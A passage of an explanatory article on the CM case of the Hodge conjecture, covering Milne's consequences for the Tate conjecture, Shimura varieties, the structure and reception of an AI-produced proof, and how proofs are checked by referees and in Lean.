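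Tate proved the conjecture for divisors on abelian varieties over finite fields in 1966, so it is known to hold for this surface. Higher codimension is harder, and at first nobody knew whether progress on Hodge's conjecture would help. According to Milne's survey *The Work of John Tate* (2012), Tate saw "no direct logical connection" between the two conjectures when he stated his own in 1964. Mathematicians later found connections, but only for abelian varieties. Pohlmann proved in 1968 that the two conjectures are equivalent for CM abelian varieties, with Tate's conjecture taken over number fields. Piatetski-Shapiro proved in 1971 that Tate's conjecture for abelian varieties in characteristic zero implies Hodge's for abelian varieties. Milne's 1999 theorem was the first of these results to cover finite fields.

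### Milne's route from Hodge to Tate

Most complex abelian varieties have no complex multiplication (CM), but every abelian variety over a finite field has as much commuting symmetry as its dimension allows, because Frobenius is a symmetry that commutes with all the others. Honda and Tate showed that for every abelian variety *A*₀ over a finite field, one can enlarge the field and find a CM abelian variety *A* whose equations, reduced modulo *p*, define a variety isogenous to *A*₀. It is therefore enough here to know the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, rather than for all abelian varieties.

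If the Hodge classes on *A* are algebraic, they come from subvarieties that can be reduced modulo *p* along with *A*, so the reduced classes are algebraic on *A*₀. But *A*₀ can have Tate classes that do not come from *A*, as *E* × *E* does modulo 3, where the additional classes were divisors. Milne's proof shows that divisors and reduced Hodge classes together account for all Tate classes, once one considers all CM abelian varieties at the same time.

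The proof compares symmetry groups. Each kind of class on an abelian variety and its powers has one, made up of the linear transformations of *H*¹ that preserve all classes of that kind, up to a standard scale factor. The more classes there are, the smaller the group. For *E*, a transformation that preserves the Hodge classes can multiply the two lines of *H*¹ by any nonzero numbers *s* and *t*. It then multiplies the four Hodge products by *st*, and the other two products by *s*² and *t*². Modulo 3, a transformation must also preserve the classes of the new curves, which forces *s* = *t*. Frobenius is multiplication by −3, and the smallest group that contains it and is defined by polynomial equations is this same group with *s* = *t*.

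Three groups are known in general: the group *H* that preserves the Hodge classes on the CM lifts, the group *D* that preserves the divisor classes on the reductions, and the group *F* that Frobenius generates. The Tate classes are those that *F* preserves. Milne proved unconditionally that *F* is the intersection of *H* and *D*. Let *M* be the group that preserves all algebraic classes on the reductions.

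- *M* contains *F*, because every algebraic class is a Tate class.
- *M* lies inside *D*, because divisors are algebraic.
- *M* lies inside *H* if the CM case holds, because the reduced Hodge classes are then algebraic too.

So *M* lies between *F* and the intersection of *H* and *D*, which is *F*. *M* and *F* are therefore equal, and by a further argument from the theory of such groups, they preserve the same classes. Every Tate class is then a combination of algebraic classes.

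The CM case enters only at the third point, but the proof needs it for all CM abelian varieties. In *The Tate Conjecture for Certain Abelian Varieties over Finite Fields* (1999), Milne extracted a version for a single variety and its powers. This version sometimes gives the Tate conjecture from the algebraicity of a few Hodge classes on a lift. Together with Schoen's results on Weil classes, it gave the first families of examples where the conjecture holds even though divisors do not suffice.

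### The standard conjecture of Hodge type

Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Hodge type concerns the signs of intersection numbers. On a surface, the conjecture is that if a divisor *D* has intersection number zero with a hyperplane section, then *D* · *D* is negative unless *D* has intersection number zero with every curve. On *E* × *E*, for example, the difference between the curves *E* × {0} and {0} × *E* has self-intersection −2. In higher dimension there is a similar condition for each codimension *r* up to half the dimension, with a sign that alternates with *r*.

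Over the complex numbers, the condition follows from Hodge theory, which expresses the intersection numbers as integrals with a definite sign. No such integrals exist in characteristic *p*. The condition is a classical theorem for surfaces there, but it is already difficult in codimension two, and Ancona's proof for abelian fourfolds appeared only in 2021. Weil had used positivity on surfaces to prove the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, and Grothendieck wanted the general statement to extend that proof to all varieties. Deligne proved the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields a different way in 1974, so that result does not depend on the conjecture. The theory of motives, described below, still depends on it in part.

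Milne showed in 2002 that the CM case implies the conjecture for abelian varieties in every characteristic. In outline, reduction modulo *p* leaves intersection numbers unchanged, so classes that come from a CM lift get the right signs from the complex numbers. The remaining classes need a longer argument, which uses positivity over the complex numbers to determine the signs over the finite field. In another survey, *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015), Milne notes that the proof works with a hypothesis somewhat weaker than algebraicity, and that the Tate conjecture over finite fields would imply this hypothesis.

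Before October 2026, the implication could also have been used to disprove the Hodge conjecture. *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* points out that one abelian variety with an intersection number of the wrong sign would have refuted both the Hodge and Tate conjectures. If the CM proof is correct, no such variety exists. Xie lists both of Milne's conclusions as consequences of OpenAI's theorem and notes that other papers in the same group of the release rely on the CM case.

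### Shimura varieties and their points modulo *p*

The simplest Shimura varieties are modular curves. Each point of a modular curve stands for an elliptic curve together with extra data, such as a chosen point of order five. In higher dimensions, the points of a Shimura variety can stand for abelian varieties with prescribed symmetries or Hodge classes. A reductive group *G*, a kind of matrix group, determines the prescribed structure. Shimura varieties of Hodge type parametrise abelian varieties with chosen Hodge classes on their powers. Shimura varieties of abelian type form a larger family whose members are closely related to those of Hodge type.

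Number theorists want to understand the cohomology of these spaces because both the Galois group of the rational numbers and Hecke operators act on it. The Hecke operators come from isogenies between the abelian varieties. The Langlands program predicts how the two actions match. One way to test the prediction is to count points of the Shimura variety over finite fields, since the counts determine how Frobenius acts on the cohomology. Counting them requires a usable description of the points modulo *p*.

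Hodge classes make this difficult. If a point of the complex Shimura variety stands for an abelian variety with a chosen Hodge class, it is unclear what a point modulo *p* should stand for. One can reduce the equations of a subvariety modulo *p*, but a Hodge class not known to be algebraic is only a cohomology class, with a separate image in ℓ-adic cohomology for each ℓ.

Langlands and Rapoport conjectured a description in 1987. It divides the points over the algebraic closure of the field with *p* elements into isogeny classes φ, and describes each class as

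*I*(φ) \ (*X*ᵖ(φ) × *X*ₚ(φ)).

For elliptic curves this is fairly concrete. Starting from one fixed curve in the isogeny class, one gets any other by choosing a lattice at every prime ℓ other than *p* and making a similar choice at *p*. The lattices together give a point of *X*ᵖ(φ), and the choice at *p* gives a point of *X*ₚ(φ). Two sets of choices give the same curve when a self-isogeny of the fixed curve takes one to the other. The self-isogenies, with division by whole numbers allowed, form the group *I*(φ), and the backslash means that one identifies choices that differ by an element of this group. The formula also describes how Frobenius and the Hecke operators act, so one can use it to count points.

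For a general group *G*, φ may not represent any abelian variety. Langlands and Rapoport replaced the abelian variety with a homomorphism from a group-like object that they built to imitate the symmetries of motives over a finite field. A motive is, roughly, a piece of a variety's cohomology that does not depend on the choice of ℓ, and the maps between motives are algebraic classes on products of varieties. Grothendieck hoped that motives would behave like the representations of a single large group. With such a theory over finite fields, φ would be a motive with extra structure of type *G*, and the formula would hold for the same reason as for elliptic curves.

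In characteristic zero, mathematicians already have a working theory of abelian motives. Deligne proved that Hodge classes on abelian varieties are absolute, so they can use those classes in place of algebraic ones. Most Shimura varieties of abelian type parametrise the resulting motives. In *Abelian motives and Shimura varieties in nonzero characteristic*, Milne (2025) describes how much this simplifies the theory and explains that the approach does not extend to characteristic *p*, because absolute Hodge classes are not defined there. The CM case and the consequences Milne derived from it give a theory over finite fields built from actual subvarieties, and a reduction map to it from the CM part of Deligne's theory.

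### What people did without it

Deligne thought the field needed a workable substitute for the Hodge conjecture more than it needed the conjecture itself. In a 2013 interview that Milne quotes, he said he would have been just as happy with another purely algebraic notion of cycle that did the same job: "For me it is motives, not Hodge, that is crucial." Milne had looked for such a notion over finite fields in *Rational Tate classes* (2007).

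A theory of rational Tate classes would assign to each abelian variety over the algebraic closure of a finite field a rational vector space of classes. Each space should contain the divisor classes and the reductions of absolute Hodge classes, and maps between abelian varieties should preserve these spaces. Classes that are independent over the rational numbers should also stay independent with ℓ-adic coefficients. Milne proved that there is at most one such theory. The comparison of groups above shows that the classes in any such theory span the Tate classes. Given two such theories, the classes common to both would form a third, which would also span the Tate classes. All three would then have the same dimension and so coincide.

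Whether a theory exists at all was a separate problem. Milne's 2025 program reduces it to a statement about numbers. One reduces an absolute Hodge class on a CM abelian variety modulo *p* and intersects it with enough divisors to leave a number. The class has a separate image for each ℓ, so this gives an ℓ-adic number for each ℓ, and one has to show that they are all the same rational number. Milne showed that it is enough to do this for split Weil classes and called that step "the crux", which was still unknown in November 2025. If the classes are algebraic, the statement follows immediately, because the number counts intersections of subvarieties. So the CM case proves the statement for CM abelian varieties, and the rational Tate classes are then the ordinary algebraic classes. Milne had already noted in a footnote that extending Markman's method to all split Weil classes would give the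 CM case and its consequences.

Kisin took a different approach that relies on no unproved hypothesis. In a 2017 paper on points of Shimura varieties modulo *p*, Kisin proved a slightly weakened form of the Langlands–Rapoport description for Shimura varieties of abelian type at primes of good reduction. It is weaker because it determines the action of *I*(φ) only up to a twist. In 2021, Kisin, Shin and Zhu controlled the twist well enough to derive the expected formula for the number of points. Neither proof produces subvarieties. Kisin follows the Hodge classes through their ℓ-adic and *p*-adic images, and shows that every isogeny class contains a point that lifts to a CM abelian variety with the right structure.

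The CM case does not supply this last fact. The Honda–Tate lift covers only the abelian variety, but a point of a Shimura variety also carries the chosen classes, and the lift has to respect them. Milne's program relies on the work of Kisin, Vasiu and others for this, and Milne knew the fact only under some hypotheses on the Shimura variety. Someone who accepts the CM case therefore still has to prove a good deal to get the full Langlands–Rapoport description. For many Shimura varieties, number theorists also already had the point count they most wanted. The CM case mostly makes the arguments there easier, which fits the report that it removed technical difficulties from Kim's work.

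### Kim's papers on Igusa stacks

The three most recent papers on Kim's list are about Igusa stacks. In *A geometric Jacquet-Langlands correspondence for Shimura varieties*, van Hoften and Sempliner (2026) credit Mingjia Zhang with introducing them in 2023 and Kim, alone and with coauthors, with constructing them in greater generality. An Igusa stack is roughly what remains of a Shimura variety when one forgets the choice at *p*. Two points modulo *p* become the same if an isogeny of *p*-power degree connects them and respects the additional structure. In the Langlands–Rapoport formula, the Igusa stack corresponds to keeping φ and *X*ᵖ(φ) and dropping *X*ₚ(φ), but for the whole space at once rather than one isogeny class at a time.

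The Igusa stack maps to a space called Bun_G, which depends only on the group *G* at the prime *p*. Fargues and Scholze used Bun_G to give a geometric form to the local Langlands correspondence, the part of the Langlands program that concerns one prime. One can recover the Shimura variety from the Igusa stack by putting the choice at *p* back in, so Kim and his coauthors can apply the results of Fargues and Scholze to the variety's cohomology.

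*Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties* (2024), by Daniels, van Hoften, Kim and Zhang, constructs the stacks for Shimura varieties of Hodge type and proves that the Galois action at *p* on the cohomology is compatible with the correspondence of Fargues and Scholze. Zhang had earlier treated the case in which the prescribed structure consists of symmetries and a polarisation. Kim's *Uniqueness and functoriality of Igusa stacks* (2025) shows that the stack does not depend on the choices in its construction, and that maps between Shimura varieties give maps between their Igusa stacks. *Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties II* (2026), by the same four mathematicians, extends the theory to abelian type. It cites the paper by Kisin and the one by Kisin, Shin and Zhu, so Kim works directly alongside the methods developed while the CM case was open.

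The sequel appeared in March 2026, seven months before OpenAI's release. Kim does not seem to have posted a paper since then that uses the CM case, and he does not say which difficulties the theorem removed, either in the *Financial Times* quotation or on his web page. What follows is an inference from the published work of Kim and his collaborators.

The theorem is most likely to enter in the handling of Hodge classes modulo *p*. To say that an isogeny "respects the additional structure", one has to compare the images of the chosen Hodge classes in every ℓ-adic theory and in the *p*-adic one, and check that they are compatible. At a point with a CM lift that carries the same classes, the CM case shows that each of them is the class of a combination of subvarieties. The reduction of that combination has a class in all of these theories, so some of the checking becomes unnecessary.

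The theorem could also enter Kim's field through the work of Kim's adviser, van Hoften. In September 2026 van Hoften and Sempliner conjectured that the Igusa stacks of two different Shimura varieties are often isomorphic, at least over a large part of each, when the varieties' groups agree at every prime except possibly *p*. Such relations exist only modulo *p*. For example, when *p* splits in a real quadratic field, a Hilbert modular surface modulo *p* contains Shimura curves modulo *p* that belong to quaternion algebras over that field. Van Hoften and Sempliner prove their conjecture outright for one class of unitary groups. For certain orthogonal and symplectic groups, their theorem assumes that suitable correspondences exist between the two Shimura varieties modulo *p*, a result that Xiao and Zhu have announced. A theory of motives over finite fields would give a reason to expect these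 correspondences. One could twist a motive with structure given by one group into a motive with structure given by the other, because modulo *p* there is no Hodge type for the twist to preserve. This would match the points of the two varieties, but one would still need to show that the matching varies algebraically.

A large part of Kim's work probably gains nothing from the CM case. Much of the effort in these papers goes into *p*-adic geometry, such as showing that a quotient has good properties or that an integral model is the right one, and knowing that a class is algebraic doesn't help with that.

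### A theorem before and after October 2026

Milne's theorem of 1999 has the following form.

*If every Hodge class on every CM abelian variety is algebraic, then the Tate conjecture holds for every abelian variety over a finite field.*

For 27 years, number theorists who wanted to use the conclusion of Milne's theorem had to assume its hypothesis or find a special case in which someone had proved the conclusion directly. Spieß had proved it for products of elliptic curves, and Lenstra and Zarhin for abelian varieties that satisfy a condition on the eigenvalues of Frobenius. In August 2026, Matt Broe used Markman's theorem to prove it for all abelian fourfolds over finite fields.

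*The Tate conjecture holds for every abelian variety over a finite field.*

This covers every dimension, so Broe's result became a special case within about two months. Broe and Ruofan Jiang present it this way in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*. Their survey of earlier work describes the Tate conjecture over finite fields as a consequence of the CM case, and the corresponding bibliography entry gives a title and a year but no author.

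Broe and Jiang's own theorem concerns abelian fourfolds over function fields of characteristic *p*, whose elements are functions on a variety over a finite field. An abelian variety over such a field need not have complex multiplication, even up to isogeny, so Milne's argument does not apply, and their proof does not use the CM case. They had to compare Frobenius and Galois symmetries with those of well-chosen lifts to characteristic zero, and then use Markman's theorem on fourfolds. In higher dimensions, the Tate conjecture over function fields is still open in general.

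## What is known of OpenAI's proof

Anyone who now treats the Tate conjecture over finite fields as a theorem in every dimension relies on one manuscript in OpenAI's public repository. Its theorem states that every Hodge class, in every codimension, is algebraic on every complex abelian variety with complex multiplication, with no restriction on the dimension, the field or the CM type. The manuscript adds Milne's two consequences. It also cites Hazama and Abdulali for the generalised Hodge conjecture, which predicts when a whole piece of a variety's cohomology comes from a subvariety.

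Xie's survey is the fullest public description of the argument. For each of the survey's 38 groups, an AI model read the papers, picked out up to three techniques that looked new and searched the literature for precedents. A later review compared the stated theorems and some of the supporting arguments with the repository. Xie says that none of this certifies a proof, but readers can use the survey to see how the argument is built and which parts need the closest reading.

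### The manuscript

The source file contains about 3,900 lines of TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs. Xie draws on such summaries for two other theorems but mentions none for the CM case, so it is probably not one of the ten. If so, outsiders do not know what OpenAI asked the model, how many attempts failed, or how much people at the company steered it. This lack of information is especially unfortunate because the result came from outside the fixed procedure that OpenAI described for the rest.

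OpenAI keeps a public history of changes to the repository. By Leech and colleagues' count, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others by 10 October. They call repairs on this scale normal in frontier mathematics. Xie records no correction to the CM proof and notes that it does not cite the withdrawn paper on eightfolds. The other papers in the same group use the CM theorem but supply no step of its proof, so the proof does not depend on other unchecked papers in the release. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers does depend on two such papers.

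### The September reports on the full conjecture

Some readers had expected a much larger result. On 11 September 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had made substantial progress on a second Millennium Prize Problem, which according to the latest rumours was the Hodge conjecture. Later that month, the technology publication The Information published Palazzolo's newsletter *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*. Cao had heard a contrary rumour, that OpenAI had very possibly constructed a counterexample.

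The CM theorem neither proves nor disproves the full conjecture. It covers only countably many varieties up to isogeny, and if the proof is correct, any counterexample must be a variety without CM.

The question remains open even for the abelian varieties closest to the CM ones. Each family of Weil type contains CM members arbitrarily close to any given member, and the Weil classes on those CM members are now known to be algebraic. Taking limits does not extend this result to the other members, because the members on which a given class is algebraic form a countable union of closed subfamilies, which might contain only the CM members and a few small subfamilies.

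### Swapping signs between CM types

The first part of the proof reduces every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to one kind of relation between four CM types. One example is the fourfold from the quartic polynomial *x*⁴ − 4*x*² − *x* + 1, which has CM type {1+, 2+, 3−, 4−} and whose leftover Hodge classes come from the set {1+, 2+, 3+, 4+}. Milne's version of André's reduction replaces this fourfold by a product of four larger abelian varieties, one for each member of the set, all with complex multiplication by the same field *M*.

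One can write the CM types of these four factors as rows of signs. Each column stands for an embedding of *M*, and a factor's sign there is plus if its line in *H*¹ has type (1,0) and minus if it has type (0,1). Conjugate embeddings have opposite signs, so half of the columns are enough. In this example, that half contains only six different columns.

| Factor | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
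| 1 | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | − | − | + | − | + | + |

Every column has two pluses and two minuses, as Pohlmann's rule requires. No row in the table is the opposite of another. If the rows formed two opposite pairs, each pair would give classes of type (1,1), which are algebraic by Lefschetz's theorem, and multiplying the classes from the two pairs would complete the proof.

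Exchanging the entries of rows 2 and 3 in the first and last columns changes row 2 to − − − + + +, the opposite of row 1, and row 3 to + + − + − −, the opposite of row 4. This single swap turns the difficult class into a product of divisor classes.

The same procedure works for any number of rows. If rows 1 and 2 have the same sign in a column, some later row must have the opposite sign there, because the column balances, and row 2 can swap signs with that row. After finitely many swaps, row 2 is the opposite of row 1. The procedure then repeats with the remaining rows, whose columns still balance.

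It remains to show that a swap is a geometric operation. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the sign patterns of two rows before a swap, and *v*₃ and *v*₄ the patterns afterwards, then

*v*₁ + *v*₂ = *v*₃ + *v*₄

in every column. This equation means that a certain Hodge class on the product of the four corresponding abelian varieties links the pair before the swap to the pair after it. If that class is algebraic, it carries algebraic classes from one side of the swap to the other. Proving this for all sign patterns that satisfy the equation proves the CM case.

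According to Xie, the manuscript calls this reduction a small advance on work by Hazama, by André and Milne, and by Gao and Ullmo. That seems fair. Moving *v*₃ and *v*₄ to the other side of the equation gives four CM types whose signs cancel everywhere, which is the condition for Weil classes in degree four. The earlier reductions of André and Hazama had already led to this point. A specialist would have no trouble following the proof up to here, and anyone can check the sign argument by hand.

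### Surfaces inside a product of four abelian varieties

The new part of the proof is producing a subvariety for each such relation. Xie's summary of this part is very condensed, but the ingredients it mentions suggest that it works as follows.

Let *A*₁ to *A*₄ be the abelian varieties with sign patterns *v*₁ to *v*₄, and suppose that a single compact surface *S* has a map to each of them. Together the four maps send *S* into the product, where its image is an algebraic surface. To find out whether the class of this surface has a component in the required space, one integrates suitable forms over *S*. Unless the relation is one that divisors already account for, there is an embedding at which all four signs are plus. Let ω₁ to ω₄ be the holomorphic one-forms on the four varieties that belong to this embedding, pulled back to *S*. The number to compute is

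∫ ω₁ ∧ ω₂ ∧ ω̄₃ ∧ ω̄₄,

taken over *S*. If it is not zero, the surface supplies a nonzero algebraic class of the kind needed. The field *M* then moves this class around to span the whole space, just as one nonzero Weil class was enough for van Geemen and Rapagnetta.

The surfaces are quotients of the unit ball in two complex dimensions by a discrete group of symmetries. The group comes from a Hermitian form on a three-dimensional vector space over a CM field. At one real place, which is an embedding of the field's real subfield in the real numbers, the form has two signs of one kind and one of the other. At the other real places it is definite, so all three signs agree. Ball quotients of this kind are Shimura varieties, and number theorists have studied their cohomology for decades.

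The manuscript constructs one-forms on such a surface from theta series, which are infinite sums over the points of a lattice. Suitable coefficients in their Taylor expansions give holomorphic one-forms, and products of these give forms of type (2,0), such as ω₁ ∧ ω₂ and ω₃ ∧ ω₄ in the integral above. Xie describes this as extending work by Kudla and Millson and by Bergeron, Millson and Moeglin.

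The hard part is showing that the integral is not zero. For an arbitrary pair of forms on a surface, there is no reason to expect a nonzero integral. If the two products were the same form ξ, the integral of ξ ∧ ξ̄ would be positive up to a constant, and therefore nonzero, but the products are the same only if no signs have been swapped.

The manuscript addresses this with what Xie calls "fixed-input variation". A theta series depends on choices at the ordinary primes and on a choice of complex structure at the real places. The proof fixes the choices at the primes, which also fixes the surface, and changes only the complex structure at the places where the form is definite. The integral varies continuously, so it stays nonzero. Weak approximation, a theorem that lets one replace real data with nearby rational data, then gives a rational choice with the other sign pattern. The AI reading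 found no precedent for this step.

This is also the step that one cannot follow from the public description. Continuity keeps an integral away from zero only near the starting point. A sign pattern is discrete, so one would expect to travel some distance before it changes. In the summary, Xie does not explain why the second pattern lies close enough to the first, or what else keeps the integral from vanishing on the way. The manuscript may well contain a proper argument for this. Xie lists the continuity claim as a central analytic point to check, and if the proof has a serious gap, it is likely to be here.

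### Finding the right abelian variety

The surface must also map to the four particular abelian varieties in the relation, and having enough one-forms does not guarantee this. Every one-form on a surface comes from its Albanese variety, the abelian variety through which all maps from the surface to abelian varieties factor, up to translation. The Albanese variety of a ball quotient can be large, and the proof has to isolate a piece of it with the prescribed CM type.

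Hecke operators do the cutting. At a prime that splits in the CM field, the manuscript obtains a cubic relation between Frobenius Φ and three Hecke operators *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃:

Φ³ − *D*₁Φ² + *qD*₂Φ − *q*³*D*₃ = 0.

For the elliptic curve *E* of the square grid modulo 5, the corresponding equation is Φ² + 2Φ + 5 = 0, with the roots −1 + 2*i* and −1 − 2*i* found earlier. This case also shows how to recover a sign from an eigenvalue. The 5-adic numbers contain a square root of −1 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. With this number in place of *i*, the first root leaves remainder 3 and the second is divisible by 5. Which root is divisible by 5 determines which line of *H*¹ has type (1,0).

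On the Albanese variety, the proof does the same thing with the cubic equation. The power of *q* that divides the relevant eigenvalue gives the sign in the CM type. Weak admissibility, a condition from *p*-adic Hodge theory, justifies going from divisibility to Hodge type. Repeating this for the different signs identifies the abelian variety up to isogeny. Xie notes that the argument avoids Rogawski's classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables, a long and technical theorem that one might have expected the proof to need.

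Xie's remaining warnings concern signs in this part. The dictionary between Hecke operators and Frobenius eigenvalues has several conventions, and the formula for the power of *q* has to use the same one throughout. A sign error in only one place would give a map to the wrong abelian variety and break the proof, but reversing every sign would be harmless because the relation *v*₁ + *v*₂ = *v*₃ + *v*₄ still holds when all four patterns change sign. Such mistakes are common and usually easy to repair, but a reader has to redo the computation to find one.

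### How the route differs from Markman's

OpenAI's argument and Markman's start from nearly the same problem but have little else in common. Markman's deformations give the Weil classes on every member of a family, with or without complex multiplication, but they require semiregularity, which Markman had not established for fields of degree greater than two.

The CM proof keeps the abelian varieties fixed. The cycles come from surfaces outside them, and only the complex structure used in the theta series varies continuously. The construction does not require low dimension or a small field, since suitable Hermitian spaces exist over CM fields of every degree. That is probably why it covers all dimensions at once. It gives no information about a typical member of a Weil family, which has too little symmetry to be a target of the maps, so neither theorem contains the other.

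Someone else was working on the same gap in the weeks before the release. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026), a September paper, starts from Hazama's result that classes of type (2,2) suffice. It proves that, up to denominators, all such classes on a CM abelian variety come from the cohomology of a sheaf built from holomorphic functions, the second Milnor K-sheaf. The corresponding sheaf of algebraic functions would give actual subvarieties. In codimension one, the passage from holomorphic to algebraic is automatic because every holomorphic line bundle on a projective variety is algebraic, but no such theorem is available in codimension two. The paper identifies the missing statement, about a boundary map in group cohomology, that would have completed the proof. OpenAI's model instead constructed the surfaces directly, and nothing in Xie's description suggests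 that it closed this gap.

Xie classifies the whole CM proof as a "combination", meaning that the ingredients are established but combining them appears new. This should make the proof easier to check than one that rests on a new theory. A specialist in theta series could examine the integral without knowing much about the Hodge conjecture, and a specialist in Shimura varieties could examine the Hecke relation. But someone would have to put the parts together to understand why the theorem is true.

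### Who has read it

No Lean version of the CM proof is on record, so any confidence in it has to come from people who have read it. The clearest endorsement from specialists is in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, where Broe and Jiang write without qualification that the result "was proved". Broe had good reason to read the manuscript closely, because it superseded his own theorem on fourfolds over finite fields. The passage appears in a revised version of his paper on that theorem, which he seems to have updated to take account of the new result.

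But the sentence appears in a literature survey, and Broe and Jiang do not say they checked the argument. Their own proof does not use it, so an error in OpenAI's manuscript would affect only one sentence of their introduction. Their wording is decent evidence that two experts find the theorem credible, but it only weakly suggests that either could explain the proof.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who works close to Kim's field, discusses the release as a whole in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He credits the papers with "tremendous ideas" but calls them "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. He does not single out the CM proof in that complaint, but it gives one reason why a competent reader might make slow progress with the proof.

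A week earlier, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) had announced on the same blog, in *oai-math-revised*, a shared repository for improving OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They invited everyone from students to professors to contribute, and asked for volunteers to review submissions in each subject. The announcement does not mention the CM case or any other particular paper. A rewritten CM proof would be much better evidence of understanding than a citation, since its writer would have to fill in the steps that the original leaves obscure.

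None of these people reports following the CM argument from beginning to end or getting stuck in it. That is consistent with Kim's doubt but doesn't confirm it, because the proof was still only two months old in early December 2026, and seminars and private correspondence leave few public records.

The content of the proof makes Kim's remark that he does not know of anyone who understands it somewhat more informative than it first appears. A large part of the proof concerns Hecke operators, slopes of Frobenius and the cohomology of Shimura varieties, which are close to the subjects of Kim's own papers with Daniels, van Hoften and Zhang. He is therefore likely to know the people best placed to check that part. If the proof had used only Hodge theory, his remark would have been weak evidence that nobody understands it, because the people who could would mostly work in another field. The theta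 series and the continuity argument are further from his work, and he could more easily have missed a reader who had mastered them.

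## What it means for a proof to be checked

To check a proof is to establish that every step follows from earlier steps or known theorems, and that the last step is the theorem as stated. A checker need not know why the argument works. For example, anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

by multiplying out both sides, and still have no idea why there should be such an identity. (The reason is that when one multiplies two complex numbers, their absolute values multiply too.) Someone else may know the reason perfectly well and write a plus sign in the first bracket on the right, which makes the identity false. So a person can check a proof without understanding it, and can understand its idea without having checked it.

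Checking also differs from understanding in that other people can do it for you. If a careful colleague has checked a theorem, you have a good reason to believe it, but you don't understand it just because your colleague does. Mathematicians depend on other people's checking all the time, since nobody can verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because of a computer check is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, but it is equally true of believing a theorem because a journal published it, so it is more useful to ask how reliable each authority is.

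### Referees, groups of experts and computers

A journal editor usually sends a submitted mathematics paper to one or two referees. A referee judges whether the result is new and whether the method could plausibly prove it, then works through the steps that look most likely to fail. Few referees verify every line of a long paper.

In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The theorem's proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company found 96 errors that referees had missed in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and none invalidated the theorem. But specialists have studied this literature for decades, so papers with fewer readers may contain more errors or more serious ones.

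For a proof that is very long or important, a group of experts may try to work through every line, but even they may not be able to establish that it is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

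Expert reading is also slow. On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another Stanford mathematician, had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that within about eight hours several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Conrad may already have known of some of them. AI can now point experts to weak places far sooner than they would reach them by reading from page one. It cannot certify a proof, because a model that finds no mistake may have missed one.

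A computer checks every step of a formal proof, however long the proof is. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. The theorem was formally verified only in November 2026.

### The steps of a Lean check

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* has a very small example, whose statement is

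`p ∧ q → q ∧ p`

This means that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold. The proof is

`fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`

In Lean, a proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair containing a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The line above is such a function. It takes a pair, `hp` and `hq`, and returns the two proofs in the opposite order. Lean users call such an object a proof term.

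The kernel, Lean's small core program, now works out what the term proves. The first entry of the output, `hq`, proves *q*, and the second, `hp`, proves *p*, so the output proves "*q* and *p*". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the author had forgotten to swap the entries, the kernel would have found a proof of *p* where the statement requires a proof of *q*, and rejected the term.

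Real proof terms are enormous, and people seldom write them by hand. Instead, they write short commands, called tactics, that generate the term. One tactic finds the proof above without any help. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stress that nobody has to trust the tactics, or whoever wrote them, because the kernel checks the finished term. This makes Lean suitable for proofs by AI.

Most statements use words that need definitions, such as "prime" or "abelian variety". The kernel replaces each word with its definition whenever a step depends on that definition. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a library that hundreds of people have built and reviewed. Hales says it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

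Finally, one checks which axioms the proof uses. Mathlib uses three, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The first allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. The second makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once an author has decided to identify them. An author can declare more axioms, and the kernel will accept any proof that follows from them, even if one of the new axioms is the theorem itself. An author can also fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which makes Lean treat the missing step as proved. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any such gap.

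### A statement that compiles but is too weak

The kernel cannot check whether a statement matches what mathematicians meant. Lean's official website gives a definition of prime numbers, followed by a proof of a theorem about them.

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor :
  ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n
```

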